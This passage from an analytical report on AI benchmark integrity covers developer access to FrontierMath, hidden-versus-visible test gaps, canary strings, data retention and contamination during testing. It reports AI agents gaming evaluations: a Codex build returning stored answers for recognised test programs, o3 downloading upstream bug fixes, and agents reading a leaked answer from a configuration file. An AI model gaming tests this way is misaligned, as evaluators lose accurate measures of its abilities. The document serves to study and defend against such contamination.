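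Developers also know how to get the best out of their systems. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised its limit on how much text a model could read and write per problem tenfold, because models increasingly ran into the old one. A developer that tests its own models every day might have warned Epoch AI sooner. Developers can also afford longer runs. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* mentions that its collection of FrontierMath results includes 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI conducted and Epoch AI graded. When a developer conducts the runs, the evaluator should fix their number in advance and grade them all, so that the developer cannot submit only the good ones.

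A benchmark is also more useful if developers adopt it. OpenAI featured FrontierMath in its o3 announcement and was still reporting scores on it for GPT-6 Astra almost two years later. Epoch AI might have struggled to get that attention for a test that no developer had helped to build.

In principle, a developer with the answer key should find broken items early, because its strongest models will keep giving the same answer to an item, and that answer won't match the key. FrontierMath provides little evidence that this happens. OpenAI had most of the solutions by January 2025, but Epoch AI did not report the benchmark's widespread errors until May 2026. OpenAI may have noticed some of them earlier, but if so, most went uncorrected. An agreement that gives a developer the answers should at least require the developer to report suspected errors.

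Rute (2025), writing in a forum for users of the proof language Lean, thought Epoch AI had made "a huge mistake" but that critics were being much too hard on it. Rute pointed out that until recently most benchmarks were public, so anyone could train on them, and that OpenAI had itself created miniF2F, a benchmark for theorem proving. By that standard, FrontierMath was unusually well protected. But OpenAI was the only developer that could read FrontierMath, and unequal access harms a ranking more than public access does.

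One reply to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* questions whether access helped OpenAI much, since it could have hired mathematicians to write similar problems for its own use. This is a good answer to contributors who worried that they had sped up OpenAI's research, because problems written for internal use would have guided that research just as well. It is a weaker defence of the scores, because OpenAI would not have announced its results on those internal problems.

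### Terms for an agreement

A co-design agreement should state in writing the limits on how the developer may use the benchmark. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* recommends separate terms for training, validation and evaluation. OpenAI's verbal promise, as Besiroglu described it, covered only training. It did not mention scoring checkpoints, testing a process reward model or commissioning similar problems. A written agreement could have ruled these out, limited the number of in-house test runs and required OpenAI to keep a log of them. Epoch AI would still have relied largely on OpenAI's word that it was complying, but a breach would have carried a legal risk.

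Contributors should know who is paying and who will see their work before they agree to take part. One FrontierMath contributor guessed from the start that a company, probably OpenAI, was behind the project, and drafted a withdrawal email but never sent it. Others might well have refused had they known, so disclosure could have made the problems slower or more expensive to collect. Disclosure would not have changed o3's score. But if Epoch AI had also published the access terms, readers would have known in December that OpenAI had tested its model on problems it already had.

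A developer can fund an evaluation without controlling what the evaluator discloses. When xAI paid for an evaluation of its model Grok 4 and provided computing credits, Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish any results. It then published a Tier 4 score of 2%. Its agreement with OpenAI also let it publish results, including the low one for o3, but it had to ask before revealing who had paid for the test.

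The strongest protection is a set of items that the funder never sees. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI withheld only solutions, which does not answer Romer's objection. In Tier 4 it withheld 20 whole problems, which does, but a score on 20 problems has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 5 for 100 problems. The evaluator should choose the withheld items at random, so that they are about as hard as the rest, and should base the main published score on them.

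The organization building a benchmark should finish the hold-out set before anyone announces a result. Wohnig and colleagues propose that test writers publish a hash of each test in advance. A hash is a short code, computed from the file, that changes if anyone alters the text. A hash published in December 2024 would have proved that FrontierMath's hold-out set existed in its final form, but Epoch AI could not have published one because the set was unfinished. However, a hash does not prove that nobody has seen the items.

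Equal access for all developers would have removed OpenAI's advantage over its competitors, but Epoch AI could not offer it without permission from OpenAI, which owned the problems. Epoch AI has since released a set of unsolved mathematics problems and sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions. Its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* commits to granting access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". This suits unsolved problems because there are no known answers to share. If Epoch AI had given every developer the original FrontierMath problems and solutions, the ranking might have been fairer, but all the scores could have been too high. Even with equal access, a high fee would exclude smaller developers.

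Evaluators can also separate the people who decide what a test covers from those who write the items. For a safety test such as AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, one group would define the hazards, such as advice on making weapons, and another would write the prompts that test for them. Developers see how people misuse their systems, so they could help define the hazards without seeing any prompts. They would still learn which subjects to prepare for, but a safety test is partly meant to encourage such preparation. For FrontierMath, OpenAI could have suggested branches of mathematics and levels of difficulty while independent mathematicians wrote the problems. Independent mathematicians did write them, but this gave little protection because Epoch AI then passed most of the finished problems and solutions to OpenAI.

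## Publishing practice tests and conformance tests

Developers who cannot see the official items still need tests they can run themselves to learn what to fix. If there is a written specification, as there is for a programming language, they can use a conformance test, a usually public suite that checks whether a system meets the specification. The evaluator can also publish a practice test made of items similar to the official ones.

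Suppose a programmer writes a C compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, by following the language's specification, and it passes all 900 test programs in a public suite. The programmer did not write it with those 900 in mind, so it will probably handle most other programs too. Now suppose an AI agent keeps changing a compiler and retains every change that makes more of the 900 pass. Once they all pass, the compiler meets those checks, but this is much weaker evidence that it handles the rest of C, because nothing steered the agent towards the parts that the suite leaves out. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports faulty programs that had passed the official tests for programming-contest problems, so official suites do have such gaps.

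### How far a pass can mislead

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on 30 programming tasks in *SpecBench*. Each task asks an agent to build a complete piece of software, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent gets a specification, some skeleton code and a visible test suite, which averages 59 tests and checks features one at a time. A hidden suite, which averages 93 tests, checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query.

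The specification tells the agent that users will combine features, and for every task the reference version passes both suites. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat any shortfall on the hidden suite as a failure to meet the specification, and define

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The researchers collected about 2,000 runs from three coding tools: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and the open-source OpenCode, which they paired with several models from Chinese developers. In each run, the agent wrote code, ran the visible tests and revised its work, and one of three search methods determined which version to develop further.

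Every model could get a near-perfect score on the visible tests, but hidden scores varied widely. Weaker models, as measured by the knowledge test MMLU, did almost as well as stronger ones on the visible tests but much worse on the hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores on average, but none had a gap of zero. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

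The largest gaps were on the largest tasks. No run had a gap above 21 points when the reference version was under 10,000 lines, but the gap reached 100 points above 25,000 lines. Zhao and colleagues fitted a trend to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

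Letting the agents work for longer did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and sometimes widened it. In one run, Codex wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Another version from the same run recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search method selected this second version because it used only the visible scores.

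Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces did not work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because it could not group rows by a column from a joined table.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The term fits the stored answers better than the database, because software can also fail on combined features because they are hard to build. Their follow-up experiment supports this. They added tests of combined features to the visible suite so that agents could work on them directly. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several other tasks. If the gap came only from a poor choice of visible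 tests, better tests should have closed it everywhere. The database improvement also amounts to only about three tests, since that task has 11 hidden tests worth about 9 points each.

### A compiler built against a public suite

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a much larger project of this kind, in which he had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler from scratch. After two weeks and just under $20,000 in computing charges, the compiler could build the Linux kernel and passed 99% of the tests in most public compiler test suites, including the "torture tests" of GCC, a widely used open-source compiler. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He warns that unless the checks are nearly perfect, Claude "will solve the wrong problem".

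Zhao and colleagues later ran this compiler on their own C tests. It passed 45 of the 46 visible tests and 249 of the 299 hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of the failures came from 61 programs that contain mistakes, such as calling a function with too many arguments. A compiler should reject these programs, but Claude's compiler accepted many of them. The torture tests check only that correct programs run correctly. Carlini's other targets, such as Linux and the database SQLite, are also valid code, so the agents could meet all these goals with a compiler that rarely rejected anything.

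The hidden score is also somewhat inflated, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests come from the torture suite the agents had worked against. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed 99 of the other 149, or about 66%, and the gap is about 31 points. The gap depends heavily on the mix of tests, because two-fifths of the 149 are programs with mistakes. The compiler passed more than 97% of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs.

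The agents had no internet access while they worked, but the model may have seen the torture tests in training. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the compiler's code and concluded that the code of LLVM and GCC was "clearly part of the training set" and that Claude had in effect translated large parts of it. GCC's developers distribute the torture tests with the compiler's source code, so a model trained on the code has probably seen the tests. This evidence is indirect, and neither Lattner nor Zhao and colleagues report that the model could reproduce a test. Memorised tests would not have enabled the compiler to build Linux in any case.

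Lattner also thought several design choices were aimed at passing tests, and he expected the compiler to do poorly on code outside its test suite. The hidden test results support that expectation for invalid programs, which the suite did not cover, but much less for ordinary valid code.

### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, keeps its official items hidden and offers developers a practice set of the same size. It sends a chatbot prompts designed to elicit harmful replies in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and counts the replies that break its rules. MLCommons had its suppliers write more than twice as many prompts as it needed. According to Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, it then drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool. Each has 12,000 prompts per language, and MLCommons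 still gave those numbers in January 2026. Developers can run four versions of the test:

| Version | Prompts | Who can see the prompts | Evaluator that judges the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Anyone | Open-source |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Developers, on request | Open-source |
| Online practice | 12,000 | Developers, on request | AILuminate's private evaluator |
| Official | 12,000 | MLCommons | AILuminate's private evaluator |

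MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide for developers, describes the online practice test as a random subset of about 50% of the "full benchmark prompt set". This probably just means the practice set, since half of the 24,000 total prompts is 12,000 and MLCommons says elsewhere that the practice and official sets have no prompts in common. If the subset did include official prompts, developers could be practising on the real test. The guide also describes the demo as a sample of the official test, but MLCommons' announcement of the demo says it came from the practice set. MLCommons should correct both statements in the guide, because an overlap would be a serious problem.

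Suppose the online practice test contained 6,000 of the 12,000 official prompts. AILuminate grades a system by comparing its rate of harmful replies with that of a reference system. If the reference rate is 2% and the developer's system gives harmful replies to 216 of the official prompts, or 1.8%, its grade is "Good". Practice results show how the evaluator judged the reply to each prompt, so the developer could find the 108 shared prompts that drew harmful replies and block only those. The official rate would fall to 0.9%, less than half the reference rate, and the grade would rise to "Very Good", even though the system would still give harmful replies to 1.8% of new prompts.

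Even without an overlap, the developer learns a lot from the online version. With 12,000 prompts, a rate near 2% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, so the developer can predict its official result closely and submit when it expects a good grade. It also sees thousands of the private evaluator's judgements. Ghosh and colleagues keep the evaluator's design secret so that developers cannot use it to filter their own systems' replies, but a developer could collect these judgements over many practice runs and train a model to imitate the evaluator.

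MLCommons advises developers not to train on the practice prompts, because their practice scores would then no longer predict their official ones. But it also offers the offline version for "iterative in-house alignment", which means adjusting a system's behaviour between test runs. The distinction is reasonable in principle, because a developer that sees its system give dangerous medical advice can either fix the general fault or train the system to refuse the 40 prompts that exposed it. The benchmark's rules discourage methods that raise scores without a matching gain in safety. MLCommons can ban offenders permanently, but it may struggle to prove which kind of fix a developer made.

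A system that has merely memorised the practice prompts will do better on them than on the official ones. Because the prompts were split at random, with 12,000 in each set, a difference of half a percentage point would be hard to explain by chance. This check can fail if some prompts are variants of each other. AILuminate's suppliers could write several variants of one idea, and a random draw may put one in the practice set and another in the official set. Training on the first then helps with the second, so the two scores stay close together. A benchmark builder can prevent this by assigning all variants of an idea to the same set.

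### When practice items resemble the hidden ones

The ARC-AGI benchmarks show that practice items similar to the hidden ones can raise scores even if no hidden item leaks. The first two benchmarks consist of puzzles made of coloured grids. A test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old solutions should not help.

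In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. GPT-4o had scored about 5% earlier that year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the 400 puzzles in the public training set. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the puzzles had helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, so its results could not show this either.

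Chollet, Knoop and colleagues argue in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that the problem has since spread. ARC puzzle files represent each colour by a number, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but the model used the correct colour names in its reasoning. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material. But knowing the colour code does not solve a puzzle, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot measure how much the exposure helped or tell whether it was deliberate.

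*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains how a developer could exploit the similarity between the public and hidden puzzles. A model writes new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, the model has practised something close to almost any puzzle the hidden set could contain. It still has to solve each hidden puzzle, but the test no longer measures how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of problems.

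ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Only 25 games are public. Another 110 are unpublished, half of them for testing commercial models through developers' servers and half for a competition. The public games are easier, and many of the unpublished ones work in ways that no public game demonstrates. ARC Prize never puts scores on the public games on its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human play.

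The official leaderboard also excludes custom software written to help a model play. In an early trial, researchers built such software around three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. With the software, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that gains on familiar games do not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But the researchers had worked on neither of these two games, so the results suggest that the gains carry over unpredictably.

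A public set so different from the hidden one is less useful for preparation. Developers cannot predict their official scores from the public games, and they cannot tell from a low official score whether the hidden games were too unfamiliar or just harder. ARC Prize can accept this because it wants to measure how systems handle games they have not seen before. MLCommons wants developers to find and fix safety faults before the official test, so it needs practice prompts that closely resemble the official ones.

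### Whether training on practice items is fair

OpenAI broke no rule by training o3 on the public puzzles. Chollet and colleagues describe the training set as a way for test-takers to learn the basic concepts the puzzles rely on, such as objects, shapes and counting. OpenAI disclosed the training, other developers could have used the same puzzles, and ARC Prize ranked o3's 75.7% result first on its public leaderboard. Working through past exam papers is not cheating either, and it may help students learn the subject better.

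This is a good defence of OpenAI's conduct, but it does not settle how to interpret the score. The score estimates how well o3 solves new ARC puzzles after training on about 300 others. It is weaker evidence of how o3 would handle a kind of puzzle it had never seen, which is what ARC-AGI was meant to measure. The distinction hardly matters for a C compiler, because buyers want it to handle C and do not mind how much its builders practised. Evaluators should therefore say in advance whether developers may train on the practice items. One useful safeguard that Ghosh and colleagues list is requiring developers to disclose any training or design changes aimed at the sample prompts.

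### Designing the practice and hidden tests together

A builder with a written specification can follow SpecBench and draw the hidden tests from different combinations of requirements. Twenty features give only 20 single-feature tests, but 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so there is plenty of material for a hidden suite. Every hidden test must still follow from the published specification. Some tests in SWE-bench Verified failed this requirement because they depended on details that the task never mentioned. The builder should also look for kinds of requirement that the visible suite omits. A few invalid programs among the public compiler tests would have shown Carlini's agents that rejecting bad code mattered, and the hidden suite could then have used different invalid programs.

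Some hidden tests should be of the same kind as the visible ones, to help explain any gap between visible and hidden scores. Suppose a system passes 98% of the visible single-feature tests, 95% of the hidden single-feature tests and 60% of the hidden tests that combine features. Memorising the visible tests can explain only about 3 points of the 38-point gap, and the system's main difficulty is with combining features. If it instead passes only 62% of the hidden single-feature tests, it has probably learned the visible tests themselves.

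Combined tests may also be harder for every system, so the builder needs a baseline. Suppose a system whose developer never used the visible suite passes 70% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones. Difficulty alone then seems to lower the score by about 10 points. If a system developed against the visible suite scores 98% and 65%, its gap is 33 points, and about 23 of them need another explanation.

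Evaluators should publish both the practice score and the official score, along with the number of tests behind each. MLCommons prohibits developers from publishing practice results, which stops them from presenting a practice grade as an official one. But MLCommons could run both tests itself and publish the two results together. Suppose one compiler passes 98% of the visible tests and 65% of the hidden ones, while another passes 90% of the visible tests and 80% of the hidden ones. A buyer who sees only the visible scores will choose the first, although the second is more likely to work on the buyer's own code.

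## Keeping items private before and during testing

Developers are supposed to study practice items, but the official items must stay out of training data for as long as the test is in use. The weakest protection is labeling a file as off-limits for training, and the strongest is complete secrecy. Stronger protections depend on fewer people behaving well, but they make it harder for outsiders to read and check the items.

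### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique piece of text that a benchmark's creators put in its files. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a set of calculation and error-detection problems in medical physics, includes one in every item. *BetterBench* (2024) describes two uses for these strings. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove every document that contains it. The benchmark's creators can also test whether a finished model can reproduce the string, which it could hardly do if the long random code had not been in its training data.

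Filtering works only if developers choose to do it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* that a canary does not stop a developer who wants to train on the test. Filtering also misses any copy without the canary string, such as a forum post that quotes one question.

BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks, introduced canary strings in 2022. Many later benchmarks included the same string so that developers could filter out all of them at once. But *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports finding canary strings in GPT-4 and two Claude models, and more recently in Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The developers of these models evidently did not remove every document with a canary. They may still have removed the test items, because the models could have learned the string from blog posts about AI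 evaluation.

Google filters its training data by searching for the text of benchmark questions, not for canary strings. The post argues that this misses benchmarks Google has not thought to exclude, as well as discussions of test questions, such as ornithologists debating one about hummingbirds. A Google employee replied that text matching is the stronger method and should catch the hummingbird discussion with or without a canary. It probably is stronger for benchmarks on Google's list, but only a canary can catch a benchmark that is not on the list. The employee would use both.

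*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes text matching in more detail. The developers compared all their training data with 208 benchmarks, looking for shared sequences of eight words or word pieces, and removed the documents that matched. In the worst-affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents matched. Like any text matching, this misses paraphrases and translations. Developers also cannot search for test items they do not have, so the method does not help if a hidden test leaks onto the web.

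### Password-protected and gated files

*Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) recommends putting test items in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. People can then open the file, but the programs that collect web pages for training usually cannot. Ordinary compression is not enough, because some of these programs unpack archives automatically. The paper also recommends a licence that forbids distributing altered versions, including unprotected copies.

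This method works only if everyone who opens the file cooperates, since one researcher can undo it by uploading an unprotected copy. Jacovi and colleagues assume that developers and evaluators act in good faith, and aim to guard only against accidents. AI agents have since added another risk, because an agent that can browse the web and run commands could download the archive during a test and enter the published password itself.

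A gated download requires users to sign in and accept terms before they receive the file. This keeps out automatic collection and gives the creators a list of who has a copy. The terms can also forbid reposting, as *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends. But if a copy appears on a public site, the creators can't tell from the list who posted it. Model developers' staff can also register, so the creators still depend on them not to train on the items.

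### Withheld answers and hidden items

GLUE and SuperGLUE, two older tests of language understanding, publish their test questions but not the answers. Researchers submit their systems' answers to a server, which returns a score. Nobody can copy the answer key from the web, but a developer can pay for solutions, as Romer pointed out about FrontierMath's hold-out set. Jacovi and colleagues note that this can even happen by accident, if a developer has people label questions without knowing the questions come from a benchmark.

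The host also has to keep the server running and persuade people to use it. Jacovi and colleagues looked at five datasets with leaderboards of this kind and found an average of 4.2 models per dataset whose creators had cited the dataset but used its public development items instead of submitting results.

If the evaluator publishes neither the questions nor the answers, web crawlers can't collect them. The evaluator still has to trust the people who write, store and run the test. Secrecy doesn't help if the answer to a private question was already public, or if developers tune their systems to the scores.

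*MedPhysBench* makes hidden items easier to replace. A program generates the 1,200 test items from a secret key, and if they leak, the creators can produce a new set with a new key. This method suits calculation questions, because a program can change the numbers and work out the new answer. It would not work for an expert's question about a rare disease. Generated items also follow fixed patterns, so developers can still train models on similar ones.

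### A format that models cannot learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a way to publish a test that models can take but cannot train on. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and stores them in a cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token it writes. The model can start answering a question from this cache and one more list of numbers for the final token. Training on the question requires the tokens themselves, because a model trains by predicting each token from the ones before it. The researchers would therefore publish these numbers for each question, along with the expected answer in plain text, but not the question itself.

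The plan works only if nobody can turn the cached numbers back into text. Other researchers have recovered text from caches, although their attack works much less well on the design that many current models use. It may be easier to load the cache into the model and ask it to repeat the question, since a cache that lets a model answer a question will often let it repeat the question too. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest adding noise or scrambling the cache, but this would have to stop the model from repeating the question without making its answers worse.

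A cache also works only with the model that produced it. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose creating caches with one or more widely used models and translating them for others. They cite experiments in which researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss in performance. These results are encouraging, but errors could build up over a long answer, and a translation that worked better for some models than others would distort the ranking. Developers of closed models would also have to load the caches themselves, since their public services normally take text.

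The format does not suit conversations or agent tasks, where each new input depends on what the system has just done. Storage is a smaller problem. The cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 GB with Llama 2 7B, but Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that compression could reduce this to 350 MB. Outsiders would still be unable to read the questions, which is one of the main drawbacks of a private test.

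### Why testing a closed model exposes the items

An evaluator can download an open-weight model, run it on their own computers and keep the test items there. A closed model runs only on servers its developer controls, so the evaluator has to send every question as a prompt. The developer could record the prompts and later train on them. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with school exams, where a student remembers only some of the questions.

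Jacovi and colleagues consider a test item compromised for all of a company's models once it has been sent to one of them in a prompt, unless the company guarantees not to train on it. In 2023 they urged evaluators to refuse to test closed models without that guarantee. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but this gives no more protection than it does on GLUE. Google DeepMind (2026) has begun a pilot that confines the items to a cryptographically protected environment, but most evaluators still rely on contracts.

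### ARC Prize's tiers

Besides its public tasks, ARC Prize has two unpublished sets. Its *Official Testing Policy* gives only a few trusted parties access to the private set, which is for the competition. Testing commercial models on the other set sends its tasks to the developers' servers. ARC Prize acknowledges that some of these tasks may leak over time, so it calls this set "semi-private".

ARC Prize requires a zero-data-retention agreement from every provider whose models it tests. It also turns off web search, because a model could put part of a hidden task into a search query. Before running an outside team's software on the semi-private set, ARC Prize checks that the code does not record sensitive information or contact unknown services. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

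ARC Prize also limits which models it tests. A commercial provider normally needs more than $10 million in monthly revenue, because ARC Prize reasons that a company with many customers has to build models that do more than pass one benchmark. The revenue requirement reduces the number of companies that receive the tasks, but it also keeps smaller developers off the main leaderboard, however well they protect data.

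Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the developer promises to process each prompt without keeping it. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Anthropic offers some customers a similar arrangement, but may store content to comply with the law or to combat misuse or harm. It also keeps the results of its automatic safety checks.

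The exception for misuse hardly matters for ARC's coloured grids, but it matters much more for a safety benchmark, whose prompts may ask for help with weapons or cyberattacks. A developer is most likely to keep those prompts, because they look like misuse.

An agreement may not cover every feature or model either. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists code execution among the features that are not covered, so an evaluator who lets a model run code on Anthropic's servers may lose the protection. OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to exclude particular customers' use of some models. It would then keep their prompts in encrypted logs that human reviewers could not see unless the law required it.

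The terms can also change while a benchmark is in use. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*). An evaluator who insisted on zero retention would have had to skip those models or negotiate an exception. In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) reports that the company backed away from the policy in September after businesses objected, but that its new system would provide the protections of zero retention only "eventually". ARC Prize's policy makes no exception for such models. Evaluators therefore need to check the terms for each model and feature just before a test, and publish what they find.

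Even with the best terms, evaluators have to take the developer's word for what happens on its servers. They cannot see whether it deleted the prompts or whether a fault left copies in a log. A breach could lead to legal action against the developer only if someone discovered it.

### Leaks during the test

A system can find the answers to some test items while working on them. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it was not meant to have and would not have in real use. This can happen even if the model predates the benchmark and has never trained on it.

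CAISI used to allow internet access in its SWE-bench Verified tests so that agents could install software. OpenAI's o3 used that access to download newer versions of the code it was supposed to repair, and read how the project's programmers had fixed the bug. Other evaluators found that agents could look up fixes offline, because the test's copy of the code still included later changes in its version history. CAISI had also left an answer in a configuration file in a set of hacking puzzles, and agents found it.

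Hamin and Edelman found that agents succeeded through solution contamination in at least 0.3% of CAISI's logs for the hacking puzzles and 0.1% of those for SWE-bench Verified. The true rates could be higher, because the AI tool they used to search the logs may have missed some cases. The models in the logs date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable agents may be better at finding answers.

The rates are much higher when an agent searches the web to answer well-known test questions. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* tested Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. On one, MedMCQA, the agent found pages with the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. On the turn when it found such a page, its working answer was right 19% of the time, counting a missing answer as wrong. On the next turn, it was right 79% of the time.

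Finding an answer online does not always raise a score by much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from the benchmark MedQA. It scored 99% with web search, but it already scored 97% without it.

The study's main estimate, that such leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, is also doubtful. It comes from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored about 4 points higher on the whole set than on the questions where its search results showed no sign of benchmark material. But it found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most 2 points. The rest of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty.

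The most direct precaution is to freeze the environment, giving every agent the same fixed copy of the files and software it needs. The evaluator has to delete version histories, leftover solutions and anything else created after the problem. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline. In hacking tests, agents may still install software and visit approved sites, because they have legitimate uses for both.

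Searching is part of a research agent's task, so evaluators cannot just disconnect it from the internet. They can give every agent the same closed collection of documents, but they must also check that collection for the answers. The commercial agent Valyu, which seems to search curated sources, found no leaked answers to 100 MedQA questions, but it found them for 78% of questions in PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in PubMed, a database of medical research.

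Evaluators can catch some remaining cases by reading transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent did. CAISI uses several AI models to search transcripts for suspicious steps, and people check what the models find. The models did better when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of cheating. CAISI also recommends stating the rules clearly in the prompt and failing any solution that breaks them.

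Reviewing transcripts can leak private items. If the evaluator sends transcripts and intended solutions to a commercial model, the developer's servers receive the answer key as well as the questions. Running an open-weight model on the evaluator's own computers avoids this. Evaluators also need the full transcript, but commercial research agents often provide only a final report and a list of the pages they visited.

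### What secrecy costs

The SWE-bench project publishes transcripts from systems on its leaderboard, so when users discovered the problem with version histories, they could check how much it had affected the results. CAISI learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that those evaluators had run the same test without internet access. If the items and transcripts are private, outsiders cannot make these checks, rerun the test, find many of the faulty items, or see whether a test of "medical reasoning" covers more than heart disease.

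Truong and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep a benchmark's content private and make its design public, which they argue can avoid much of this drawback. The content includes the questions and answers. The design is what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Truong and colleagues take the SAT, the US college admissions test, as their main model. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. NIST's face recognition tests also combine secret images with public protocols and detailed reports. They are more critical of SEAL, a set of private leaderboards from Scale AI, because the company also sells training data to developers. That data could resemble the test, and outsiders cannot check whether it does. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, publishes almost everything,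 which makes it easy to audit but also easy to train on.

They are less clear about scoring: they count the rules for marking and combining answers as private content, but elsewhere call for openness about how scores are derived. Evaluators should publish these rules, because if the weights are secret, readers cannot tell whether the evaluator changed them after seeing the results. A developer that does not know which skills count most may work on all of them, but evaluators can get much the same effect by publishing the weights and hiding the items.

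*What information should AI evaluators share?* is Canada's contribution to a series by the AAIMES Network, an international network of government bodies. It recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default. At a minimum, they should explain the purpose, the method, the system's settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. They should withhold dangerous material, attack methods that would help criminals, and test items at risk of contamination. For private datasets with dangerous content, they can still describe how they built and checked the set, and perhaps publish invented examples.

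The two proposals are similar in practice. The Canadian post suggests releasing part of a test set and withholding the rest as a control, but concedes that developers could use the released items to generate similar training data. It concludes that the risk would fall substantially only if a large proportion of the test set were withheld.

A published design does not prove that the hidden items match it. Truong and colleagues note that outside experts continually review the SAT. For an AI test, the outsiders who check the answer key in confidence can also check the items against the design. The Canadian post distinguishes what the public, trusted bodies and developers should each see, and says developers may need detailed findings to fix faults. The evaluator should take these findings from practice items where possible, and replace any hidden items it must reveal.

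*MedPhysBench* published a hash that fixes the hidden items' parameters, and others that fix the wording and the grader. If its creators release the secret key after retiring the set, anyone will be able to regenerate the items and confirm that they are the original ones. Evaluators with handwritten items can instead release the hashed file once they retire the set.

For a test that includes closed models, a reasonable schedule would be:

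| Material | Public | Outside reviewers, in confidence | Developers of tested systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, coverage, scoring rules and funding | Before testing | Before testing | Before testing |
| Practice items and answers | Before testing | Before testing | Before testing |
| Hash of the hidden items | Before testing | Before testing | Before testing |
| Hidden questions | After retirement | Before testing | During testing, as prompts to closed models; otherwise after retirement |
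| Hidden answers | After retirement | Before testing, once they have tried the questions | After retirement |
| Transcripts for practice items | With the results | After the test | After the test |
| Transcripts for hidden items | After retirement | After the test | After retirement |
| Scores, uncertainty, system settings and data-retention terms | With the results | Before publication | Before publication, with no power to block it |
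| Dangerous items and methods of attack | Never | Only if their work requires it | After the test, if needed to fix a fault |

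## Checking a system for contamination

Any developer could have trained on a public test, and even a private test may have leaked. An evaluator can look for evidence of contamination in the training data or in the system itself. The available checks depend on how much access the developer allows.

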